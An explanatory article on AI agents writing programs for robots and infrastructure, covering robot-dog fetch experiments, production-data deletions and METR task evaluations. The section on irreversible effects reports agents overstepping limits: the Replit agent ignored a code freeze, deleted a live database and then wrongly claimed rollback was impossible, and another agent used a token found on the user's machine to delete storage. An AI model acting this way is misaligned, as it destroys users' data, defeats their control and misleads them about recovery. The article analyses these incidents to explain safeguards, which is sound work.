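Agents seem to take this delay into account when they can choose how to act. In a benchmark called Embodied First Exam, agents controlled the robot directly in 61% of the sampled attempts when the simulation waited for them, but used programs in 97% when it kept running. Another way to avoid the delay is to develop the program in advance. On one task, a system called RAX spent 17 minutes generating actions during development and about 6 seconds when it ran the finished program. However, the model can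 then no longer change the program if something unexpected happens.

### The case for learned controllers

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements directly. Developers train it on recordings of robots performing tasks; OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 recordings. A VLA doesn't need anyone to write down how to fold a sleeve. This helps with clothing because a crumpled shirt has no simple position that a program could get from an object detector. When Google tested its Gemini Robotics-ER model at writing code for a real two-armed robot, every attempt to fold a dress failed.

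Learned controllers commonly plan a short series of movements, carry out part of it, and then take a new observation. ROBOCODE (Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani, 2026), a small controller that writes no code despite its name, plans 16 steps at a time and makes a new plan after 8. It can correct its movements without a language model writing another program each time.

Vision-language-action models do best on tasks like those in their training data. On eight ordinary tasks in the LIBERO simulator, a version of OpenVLA trained for those tasks succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for RoboPro, a model trained to write robot code, and 14.8% for Code as Policies.

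Programs are easier to adapt to a new goal than vision-language-action models (VLAs). If the instruction changes from putting a moka pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there, a program may need only a different object name. LIBERO-PRO tests such changes. In its published results, three well-known VLAs scored between 0% and 1%, while CaP-Agent0, which writes programs, scored between 14% and 18%.

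The VLA scores are misleadingly low. Li and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO's released code gave the VLAs the old instruction but scored them on the new goal, so a VLA that followed its instruction would fail. With the correct instruction, a version of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, scored between 11.2% and 60.6% on the four groups of tasks. When only the positions of objects changed, π0.5 averaged 25% and CaP-Agent0 averaged 20%. Newer coding agents score much higher than CaP-Agent0. OpenRUA with Opus 5 averaged 87.0% across changes of goal and position.

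### Giving the grip to a VLA

Fu, Yu and colleagues suggest combining a program that keeps track of the task with a vision-language-action model (VLA) that makes the difficult movements. SO-101 Bench compared several arrangements on the same 60 episodes.

| Who controls the robot | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with direct tool calls | 21 |
| The VLA alone | 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol writing code | 40 |
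| GPT-6.1 Sol writing code, with the VLA doing the grasping | 51 |

The direct tool calls also used a different harness, so the gap between 21 and 40 isn't entirely due to code. The 11 extra successes from adding the VLA are better evidence, because the model wrote code in both cases. The program can keep a list of what is left to do while the VLA adjusts the fingers as they close.

A program that calls a VLA needs a way to predict when the VLA is likely to work. In one study of household tasks, a skill for picking up an object succeeded 96.5% of the time by itself, but when an agent chained such skills, it completed an average of only 19.5% of the planned steps across ten tasks. Each skill had been trained from tidy starting positions, but the previous skill might leave a cup tilted or half hidden. In the theory of options, the initiation set would rule out such a start, but a VLA will produce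 movements from almost any image.

BATON, another system in the survey, adds the missing check. Before each call to the VLA, a separate agent looks at the image from the robot's wrist camera to see if the scene is ready, and the system repairs the scene if an earlier step has disturbed it. On 26 long simulated tasks, BATON succeeded 63.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Harness VLA, an earlier system, which used the same VLA and coding model. On a real arm, in two tasks that involved placing objects, BATON succeeded 47.5% of the time and Harness VLA 27.5%.

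## A robot dog that could not fetch the ball

A robot without an arm has to push objects instead of gripping them, which gives it less control over where they go. A pushed ball, for example, keeps rolling after the robot stops. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic tested whether its staff and its Claude models could program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Most of the software worked, but neither the staff volunteers nor Claude could get the robot to return the ball autonomously.

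### Two teams in a warehouse

For *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers and engineers spent a day in a warehouse in August 2025. None had much experience with robots. Anthropic split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team first used the manufacturer's controller to steer its robot and get the ball back to a patch of fake grass. It then had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write its own steering program and retrieve the ball with that. Finally, it had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

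The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the team without it finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some are wrongly described online. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was quicker at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position, although its program showed only occasional still pictures while the other team's streamed video.

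By the end of the day, the robot programmed with Claude's help could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but couldn't bring it back.

Earlier, the same robot had nearly hit the other team. Its programmers had told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, and the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off in time. The command was open loop, so nothing the robot sensed on the way could stop it. A program that read the distance ahead from the lidar and stopped one metre short of any obstacle would not have required the programmers to calculate a safe walking time in advance.

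Each condition had only one team, so a single piece of bad luck, such as the false claim, could account for much of the difference in time. Anthropic also points out that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it probably disoriented them more than it would most programmers.

### Claude without the team

Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, in a second report, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the work to Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, and repeated the test three times. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

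| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four, plus detecting the ball | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The four shared tasks were connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing a steering program and tracking the robot's position. Opus 4.7 did them about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it.

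Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. That difference is less impressive than it looks, because Opus 4.7 wrote only 8% less than the team without AI, and some of the 10,309 lines from the team with Claude went into side projects, such as a controller that took commands in plain English.

Opus 4.7 failed at the same point as the volunteers. It could move the robot behind the ball and into position to push it back, but it controlled the pushes too poorly to return the ball. People using a controller had managed to bring the ball back after some practice.

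### Tasks that give an answer at once

Connecting to a camera is easy to test, because a program either receives a picture or doesn't. After an error, the model can change a line and try again within seconds, with the camera in the same state as before. The model can test ball detection in a similar way, by running the detector on a saved picture and checking whether it marked the ball. The picture doesn't change between attempts. Coding agents have the same advantages when they work on a repository.

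A quick test can still be too narrow. The team with Claude had a green ball, so it trained its detector to find green balls. The detector worked well in testing but poorly when the ball lay on the green fake grass. But the failure was easy to see, and the team could have added pictures of the ball on the grass to its tests.

A bad push is much harder to learn from. Suppose the robot walks into the ball and the ball rolls two metres to the left. The robot may have faced the wrong way, touched the ball off-centre, or aimed at a place the ball had already left. Each mistake requires a different change to the program. The model can't repeat the push to find out which mistake it was, because the ball has moved.

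Claude has learned a physical task by trial and error when the object stayed where it was put. When Anthropic connected Claude to laboratory equipment, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further help from Claude.

### A program that corrects its pushes

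Suppose a beach ball has a radius of 20 cm, and a narrow part of the robot's front touches it 3.5 cm to one side of its centre. Ignoring friction between the two, the ball leaves about 10 degrees off course, since sin 10° is about 3.5/20. If home is 4 metres away and one push rolls the ball that far, it stops about 70 cm from home.

If the robot makes the same 10-degree error every time but pushes the ball only one metre before aiming again, the ball is about 20 cm from home after four pushes. The robot is no more accurate than before, but it can now correct for each error when it aims the next push.

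The strength of the push matters too. If the floor slows the ball at a steady rate a, a ball that starts at speed v rolls a distance of v²/(2a), so a push that is 20% too fast sends it 44% too far. A working program could correct both aim and speed:

```python
aim, speed = 0.0, 0.3        # degrees, metres per second
while distance(ball(), home) > 0.5:
    start = ball()
    wanted = direction(start, home)
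    stand_behind(start, wanted - aim)
    if distance(ball(), start) > 0.1:
        continue             # the ball moved in the meantime
    push(wanted - aim, speed)
    wait_until_still()
    end = ball()
    rolled = distance(start, end)
    if rolled < 0.1:
        raise RuntimeError("push missed the ball")
    aim += 0.5 * angle_between(wanted, direction(start, end))
    speed *= (1.0 / rolled) ** 0.5
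```

The last two lines use the result of one push to change the next. If the ball went 10 degrees too far to the left, the robot aims 5 degrees further to the right. Correcting only half the error keeps one odd bounce from spoiling the aim. If the ball rolled more than a metre, the next push is slower. The person at the controller made much the same corrections by eye.

Most of the difficulty is inside the functions. `stand_behind` has to walk around the ball without touching it. `ball` has to give the ball's position in the warehouse, but the camera shows only where the ball is relative to the robot. An error in tracking the robot therefore puts the ball in the wrong place on the program's map. The camera may also lose sight of a ball at the robot's feet. The robot dog in *Dynamic Legged Ball Manipulation on Rugged Terrains with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learned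 to dribble, had an extra camera that pointed downwards.

`push` also needs its own loop to keep the robot centred on the ball, and a language model is too slow to run it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, even without extended reasoning. A ball rolling at half a metre per second travels 2.5 metres in 5 seconds. The model could choose each push after the ball had stopped, but it couldn't correct a push in progress.

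*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a system for moving objects with a robot dog that divides the work among components running at different speeds. The language model runs about once a second, a planner 10 times a second, a learned controller 50 times, and the joint controller 200 times.

### Whether code was the obstacle

One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, did write a program that made the robot fetch the ball, so the task was possible. Ilie and colleagues don't describe this program or say how many attempts it took. The most likely explanation for Claude's failure is that it had no program suited to the way the ball moved and too few trials to find one. Ilie and colleagues think Claude would very probably succeed with more time and supporting software.

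This is a lot to infer from one kind of robot, eight volunteers and three runs of a model, carried out by the company that sells the model. Anthropic has since released several successors to Opus 4.7. One of them, Opus 5, nearly always succeeded at the CaP-X tasks in Chu and colleagues' tests, so current models may well do better at fetching the ball.

Other research supports the idea that trials matter. In *DribbleBot*, Ji, Margolis and Agrawal (2023) trained a controller in simulation, where many trials are easy to run, and then used it to make a real robot dog dribble a football over sand, gravel, mud and snow. The robot had to adjust to how the ball rolled on each surface and track it with cameras on its body.

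Practice on a real robot takes more work because somebody or something has to run each trial, judge the result and put everything back, as *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) points out. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents automate the judging and resetting for real robot arms. One task was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. All three agents they tested could write rules that solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robots, where friction and the block's movement varied.

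With automated trials, the best success rates reached 99% on several tasks, including the T-shaped block. The robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt, so an attempt could count as a success even if the first try failed. A block is also easier to control than a beach ball because it stops when the robot stops pushing it.

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. On 391 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no way to start again. Access to the exact position of every object raised this to 45%. Unlimited resets, including returns to a saved point, raised it from 28% to 53%. With both the object positions and the resets, it succeeded 68% of the time.

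Resets helped most clearly with steps that needed precision, including tight fits and contact with moving objects. GPT-6 Astra had failed 91 tasks at such steps. When rerun, it solved 19% of these with no extra help, 21% with exact positions and 36% with resets. Seeing the ball perfectly might therefore have helped Claude less than being able to retry the same push. However, a person in a warehouse can only put the ball back roughly where it was, so the retry would not be as exact as in a simulator.

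### Later tests with moving targets

Berman and colleagues used the same kind of robot as Project Fetch, a Unitree Go2, but didn't repeat the ball task. Their closest test was a simulated pinball game in which the model had to keep a ball in the air with flippers. On this game and a pendulum task, newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more over repeated attempts. On the real Go2, every model failed to walk the robot one loop around an office, mainly because it got the robot's position wrong, which would also be a problem when bringing back a ball.

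Following something that moves is easier than pushing it. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 wrote software that kept a real drone close to a walking person better than software that Andon Labs' staff had developed with coding agents. A drone that turns too far can turn back without having affected the person, whereas a robot that pushes a ball too far changes the rest of its task. The drone still couldn't find its way between rooms. It flew towards a wall that Fable 5's faulty map of the office showed as a doorway.

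The newest models still had difficulty with balls in November 2026. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup twice. All eight agents failed when they had only the robot's sensors, though seven of them made the first catch.

Wang and colleagues also had agents play football with two humanoid robots against a ready-made opponent. In one version, the agents had a graphics processor and reinforcement learning software, and most used them to train a controller. They won 4 of 20 matches, all with trained controllers. In the other version, they wrote the robots' walking movements by hand and lost or drew all 20. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a controller it had trained and lost 3–13 with movements it had written. The versions differed in other ways, including an example of training in the instructions, so the result doesn't show that training alone made the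 difference. The agents still ran programs to produce the trained controllers, but the controllers learned the details of each movement through practice in simulation.

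## Programs whose effects cannot be undone

A deleted database can be restored only if a copy exists, and a payment can be recovered only if the recipient returns it. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted live data at several companies. The owners in the best-known cases recovered their data, but more through luck than planning.

### The Replit database

Replit is a service where people build and run apps by describing them to a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an app with Replit. Most public information about what happened comes from his posts and screenshots.

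Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, instructions in a project file also barred the agent from changing anything without permission and required it to show every proposed change first. Then a query returned nothing, as if the database were empty, and the agent ran `npm run db:push`. The live database lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles, by SaaStr's count.

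This command runs whatever the project has saved under the name `db:push`. By convention, `db:push` changes the database's tables to match a description in the code. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for the database-software company Prisma, Madden (2026) warns that such commands delete any data that no longer fits the description. An empty result can also mean that a query named the wrong table or went to the wrong database. Counting the rows in another table would have taken one more turn and left the database unchanged.

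The agent's access to the database allowed it to run the command that Lemkin had forbidden. Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app. Lemkin had repeated the ban eleven times in capital letters, but it was only text in the model's prompt, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

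When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked", an explanation that Fortune (2025) and others repeated. A model's account of its own mistake is more output from the same model, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried a rollback and it worked. As The Stack points out, Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes, but the agent had no access to that documentation.

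Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. On 1 August 2025 Replit gave the agent access to the documentation. According to Replit's current instructions, the agent can edit only the development database and reads live data from a read-only copy.

Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, publishing deletes the column's data.

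### One command, two state files

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost a live system on 26 February 2026 while Claude Code was helping him move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, details the steps.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing the databases, networks and machines it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer.

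1. Without the state file, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. The agent started to delete the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tools.
3. Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop to help the agent tell the duplicates from the originals. The agent unpacked it over the current one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
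4. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to finish. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The old file listed the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database and all its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion.

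With the newer state file, which had been there before, the same command would have deleted only the duplicates. The agent's reasoning was sound for that file, so a reviewer who saw only `terraform destroy` could not have found the mistake.

### What a shell and a loop add

Suppose a course platform gives an agent three tools, `find_student`, `add_grade` and `send_reminder`. The agent can enter wrong grades, but it can't delete the table of students. With a database login, it can do anything the login permits, and with a shell, it can do anything the user's account permits, including reading files that contain other passwords.

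On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations. Railway, which hosted the data, gives its account of the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway one request to delete a storage volume. Railway later recovered the data.

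This deletion needed no loop and hardly any code. A single call to a `delete_volume` tool with the same token would have done the same damage. Limiting an agent to a list of tools therefore reduces this risk only if the list excludes tools like that.

Cyera, a security company that sells software to protect data from agents, counted incidents of this kind in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. It reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study. Of these, 137 involved real damage, and in 65 the damage came from deleted data. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository. That fits the argument about breadth, but most agents that companies use for programming have such access, so the count can't show how much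 the access raises the risk.

A program can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. The story depends on that one post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

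At the reported speed, the program would delete nearly 1,900 files in four seconds, about the shortest time a model took for one turn in the CodeStruct tests. If the model had deleted one file per turn, it could have noticed after the first few that the files belonged to the live project. Instead, the program applied the same wrong assumption to every file behind the links before the model saw any result.

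### A hundred payments, run again

Suppose a model writes a program that pays 100 survey participants $50 each. The first 60 payments succeed, but the connection fails during the 61st and the program stops with an error. The agent, or a user who sees the error, then runs the program again from the beginning.

The first 60 participants now receive a second $50, so the program has made 160 payments worth $8,000 instead of 100 worth $5,000. Restarting at number 61 would avoid these duplicates but might pay participant 61 twice. The connection may have failed before the request reached the payment service or after the service made the payment, and the program has no way to distinguish the two cases because it received no answer.

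An idempotency key is an identifier that a program sends with a request. A payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

```python
for person in participants:
    pay(person.account, amount=50,
        key=f"july-survey-{person.id}")
```

| What happens after the error | Total payments if the 61st had failed | If the 61st had gone through |
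|---|---|---|
| Start again without keys | 160 | 161 |
| Continue from the 61st without keys | 100 | 101 |
| Start again with keys | 100 | 100 |

The key has to be the same on both runs. If the program generates random keys each time it starts, the service treats the 100 requests as new and pays everyone again. A model often responds to an error by rewriting the program, and if the new version renames the job to `survey-july`, every key changes. A key that is too general could stop a payment that is due. With `person.id` alone, the service could treat August's payment as a repeat of July's.

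Database changes can have a similar protection. In Prisma 8, according to Madden, each step of a planned change includes a check that it has worked, such as whether a new column exists. When somebody runs the change again, Prisma skips any step whose result is already in place.

These methods prevent only repetition. If a program pays participants more than the $5 they should have received, it will still overpay each of them once, even if its keys work perfectly.

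### Ordinary precautions and their costs

Keeping systems separate costs money. Grigorev had combined two projects in one Terraform setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The contents of a separate test database may also differ from the live data in ways that matter. For example, adding a required field with no default value works in an empty table but can fail in one that has rows. Replit lets users try a change on a temporary copy of the live system, though publishing the change may still take the app offline briefly.

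A dry run lists what a program would do without doing it. Terraform's list of new resources alerted Grigorev to the first mistake. Later, the agent ran it with automatic approval, so nobody read a list of what Terraform was about to delete.

Somebody has to read the list a dry run produces, and the list can go out of date before the real run. Prisma 8 guards against outdated plans by storing a version marker in the database. Each planned change specifies the version it starts from and will not run on any other. In Sutton and colleagues' terms for options, the change has a written initiation set, which most generated programs lack. Dry runs are also less useful when one step needs the result of another. For example, a program that places an order and then pays for it needs an order number, which doesn't exist until the program has placed the order.

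A database transaction makes a group of changes take effect completely or not at all. If a program crashes after deleting 60 of 100 old records in a transaction, the database restores the 60. But if it deletes the wrong 100 and finishes normally, the deletion becomes permanent. Other users may have to wait for records that an open transaction has locked, so it is a poor idea to keep one open while a model takes several turns or a user is away.

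An ordinary transaction covers one database, while agents often work across several services. In 1987, database researchers proposed the saga, a way to structure long-running work in which each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which creates compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. SagaLLM therefore has to decide how to undo each step before it knows what will go wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, reports that rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it covers, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

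Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, but the token in the PocketOS case covered the user's whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process made account-wide tokens the easiest to create. To issue a narrow token, someone has to predict what access a task needs, and the agent stops whenever the token allows too little. A token that allows only payments would still let a program pay 60 people twice.

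**Backups.** Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with the database they were meant to protect, so he now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. The whole process takes 20 to 30 minutes. Even a good backup lacks anything added after it was made. If the database were copied at 2 a.m. and deleted at 11 p.m., the copy would lack 21 hours of student submissions.

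A delayed deletion avoids that gap. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident the company extended the delay to requests from programs. The delay has confused at least one user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, meirelon kept repeating a deletion because the volume still appeared in the list, although Railway had accepted the request and was waiting for the 48 hours to pass. An agent could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the deletion had failed.

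OpenAI advises using direct calls for writes, which can take a lot of the user's time if the user must approve each one. Approving 100 payments separately, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes. Approving them as one list is much quicker, but the user is less likely to notice a wrong amount.

Cyera estimates that human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company cases, РИАМО reports. This is probably optimistic if the person sees only the command or the agent's reason for it, since Grigorev saw the agent's reason for `terraform destroy` and found it convincing. A list of what the command would destroy, including the live database, would have been much harder to approve by mistake. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, so he loses much of the time an agent was supposed to save.

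### Emails and reagents

Backups and transactions can restore records, but they can't take back an email that somebody has read. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient may already have acted on it. Similarly, a laboratory robot that has dispensed an enzyme into the wrong wells can't return it to the tube. Dry runs and approval may prevent such mistakes, and a test system may reveal them early.

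Restoring the records can cause the action to happen again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's information, which a harness can always roll back by shortening the model's context, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint saves the code, the conversation with the agent, and any connected databases.

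Suppose an agent emails 100 customers, marks them in the database as contacted and then breaks something else, so the user restores a checkpoint from before the emails. The emails stay sent, but neither the database nor the conversation has any record of them, so the agent may well send all 100 again. Similarly, if a laboratory restored yesterday's inventory, it would list a tube of enzyme as full even if the enzyme had since been used up, and the next experiment would start with an empty tube.

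To avoid sending an email again after a rollback, the agent has to check, before it sends anything, a record that the rollback doesn't change, such as the email service's list of sent messages. The payment service likewise stores idempotency keys on its own computers, so they survive a rollback.

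## Tasks whose results no test can settle

An agent can check an email service's records to confirm that it sent a message, but those records don't show whether sending it was a good idea. Much ordinary work raises questions like this that no program can settle, such as whether colleagues will find code easy to maintain or whether an experiment is worth running. Much of agents' recent improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, so they may well do worse on tasks that a program can't score.

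### Long tasks and messy ones

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time that skilled people take over tasks the model completes half the time. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed people on most of them, and fitted a curve to the successes of each model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, a simple formula comes close to their results:

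P(success) = 59 / (59 + t),

where t is the number of minutes a person needs. At t = 59 this gives 50%, so the time horizon is 59 minutes. At t = 15 it gives 80%, and for a four-hour task it would give about 20%. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Length wasn't the only thing that made a task hard. Kwa and colleagues gave each of the 104 longer tasks a point for every "messiness" factor it had, out of 16. The main factors were:

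- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
- it is hard to know whether the agent or something else caused an effect;
- an early mistake can permanently lower the best possible score;
- the agent can't easily get back to the starting state;
- the agent has to use up a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses;
- the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer;
- the agent has to find out things it couldn't have known beforehand;
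- the instructions leave out part of what the scoring depends on.

Among tasks of a given length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If two tasks take a person equally long and one scores 6 while the other scores 2, agents should succeed about 32 percentage points less often at the messier one. But models had improved about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in roughly two years for both groups.

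The tasks were still quite tidy. Their average messiness score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. A program could grade every task, including the messy ones, so the study couldn't compare tasks that have a test with tasks that don't. The equal rates of improvement do suggest that a moderate amount of mess doesn't stop progress. Witkin is therefore too harsh in *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace office workers, partly because the tasks are so unrealistic.

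A task that is messy for a person may not be messy for a model. In one task, the agent had to search some folders for a number from "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a second version with meaningless file names and no mention of which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the ARA report, and guessed. It looked more widely when it had no name to search for.

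### Code that passes its tests and still isn't usable

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) examines how much automatic tests miss, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, including 4 that had passed every test, and found none fit to add to the projects without further work.

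| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes on average to repair even the changes that passed. The original programmers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job.

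Ordinary programming tools can detect some of these faults, such as bad formatting and code that the tests don't cover, so an agent could run them and fix the problems. There is no equally dependable way to judge whether a newcomer could follow the documentation. The gap between 38% and zero therefore exists partly because METR's tests did not check for faults that could have been tested.

Both projects have strict standards, the sample is tiny, and the model is now nearly two years old. According to a later news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Accepting the other half would be a big improvement on accepting none out of four, although the projects and reviewers were different.

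### METR's results in November 2026

METR has since added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

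In one of the judgement tasks, a model designs a new way to evaluate AI, and METR's researchers rate the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The lack of useful designs doesn't show whether models are catching up, since designs could improve over several generations of models before any was useful.

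METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar split inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at working out what an adversary would do.

### When a test means running a robot

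A software project usually comes with tests, which an agent can run after every edit. Agents now also write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, where somebody first has to work out how to tell whether a program succeeded. Li and colleagues argue that as programs become easy to write, a lack of trustworthy evidence about what they do increasingly limits these agents.

One example is a simulated robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove. Its fingers close beside the handle and miss it. The agent compares pictures from before and after the attempt, sees that its program aimed at the middle of the pot, changes the target to the handle, and runs the program again from fifty starting states. The robot now usually lifts the pot, though "lifted" itself needs a definition, and the agent still doesn't know whether the pot will end up upright and stable on the burner.

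This kind of feedback is valuable. ASPIRE's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO, a simulator, rose from 14% to 62% with a library of skills and with software that records each step and reruns repaired programs. But Li and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the real robot. They also cite a review of about 150 ways of checking robots' behaviour, which found a trade-off between how available a verdict is and how much it can be trusted.

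### Four kinds of bad feedback

Li and colleagues' examples and METR's include feedback that is delayed, ambiguous, expensive or misleading. An agent needs a different remedy for each.

Delayed feedback is reliable but arrives too late for the agent's next decision. Eurekaverse, a system in Li and colleagues' survey, writes programs that generate training environments for robots, and it can measure how good an environment is only after a controller has trained in it. A full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. Better code can help by trying a small version first, or by saving everything the model will need when it returns to the job the next day. More observation helps only if there are early signs of trouble, such as a crashed training run.

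Ambiguous feedback arrives on time but has several possible explanations. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes slows down by itself. If the network slows down after the agent changes a setting, the cause could be the new setting, heavier use or chance. More observation helps here, especially if the agent alternates between the old and new settings.

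Suppose the time for a job varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1%, and the new setting saves 1%. If the agent runs each setting n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n)%. With one run of each, this is 1.4%, more than the saving. With eight runs of each, it is 0.5%, so the saving is twice the standard error and the agent can be fairly confident that it's real. To detect a saving of 0.5% equally well, the agent would need 32 runs of each. A program can easily do all this in a loop if there is enough money for the runs.

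Often no test can settle whether a result is real, and feedback is then expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which agents tried to shorten the training of a small language model and could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random noise. More observation would have exposed this sooner, but it would have used up money the agents needed for new ideas. Better code can get more information from each run, for instance by testing two unrelated changes in the same set of runs. The models in METR's 2025 study also chose trials poorly. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when probes had to be used sparingly.

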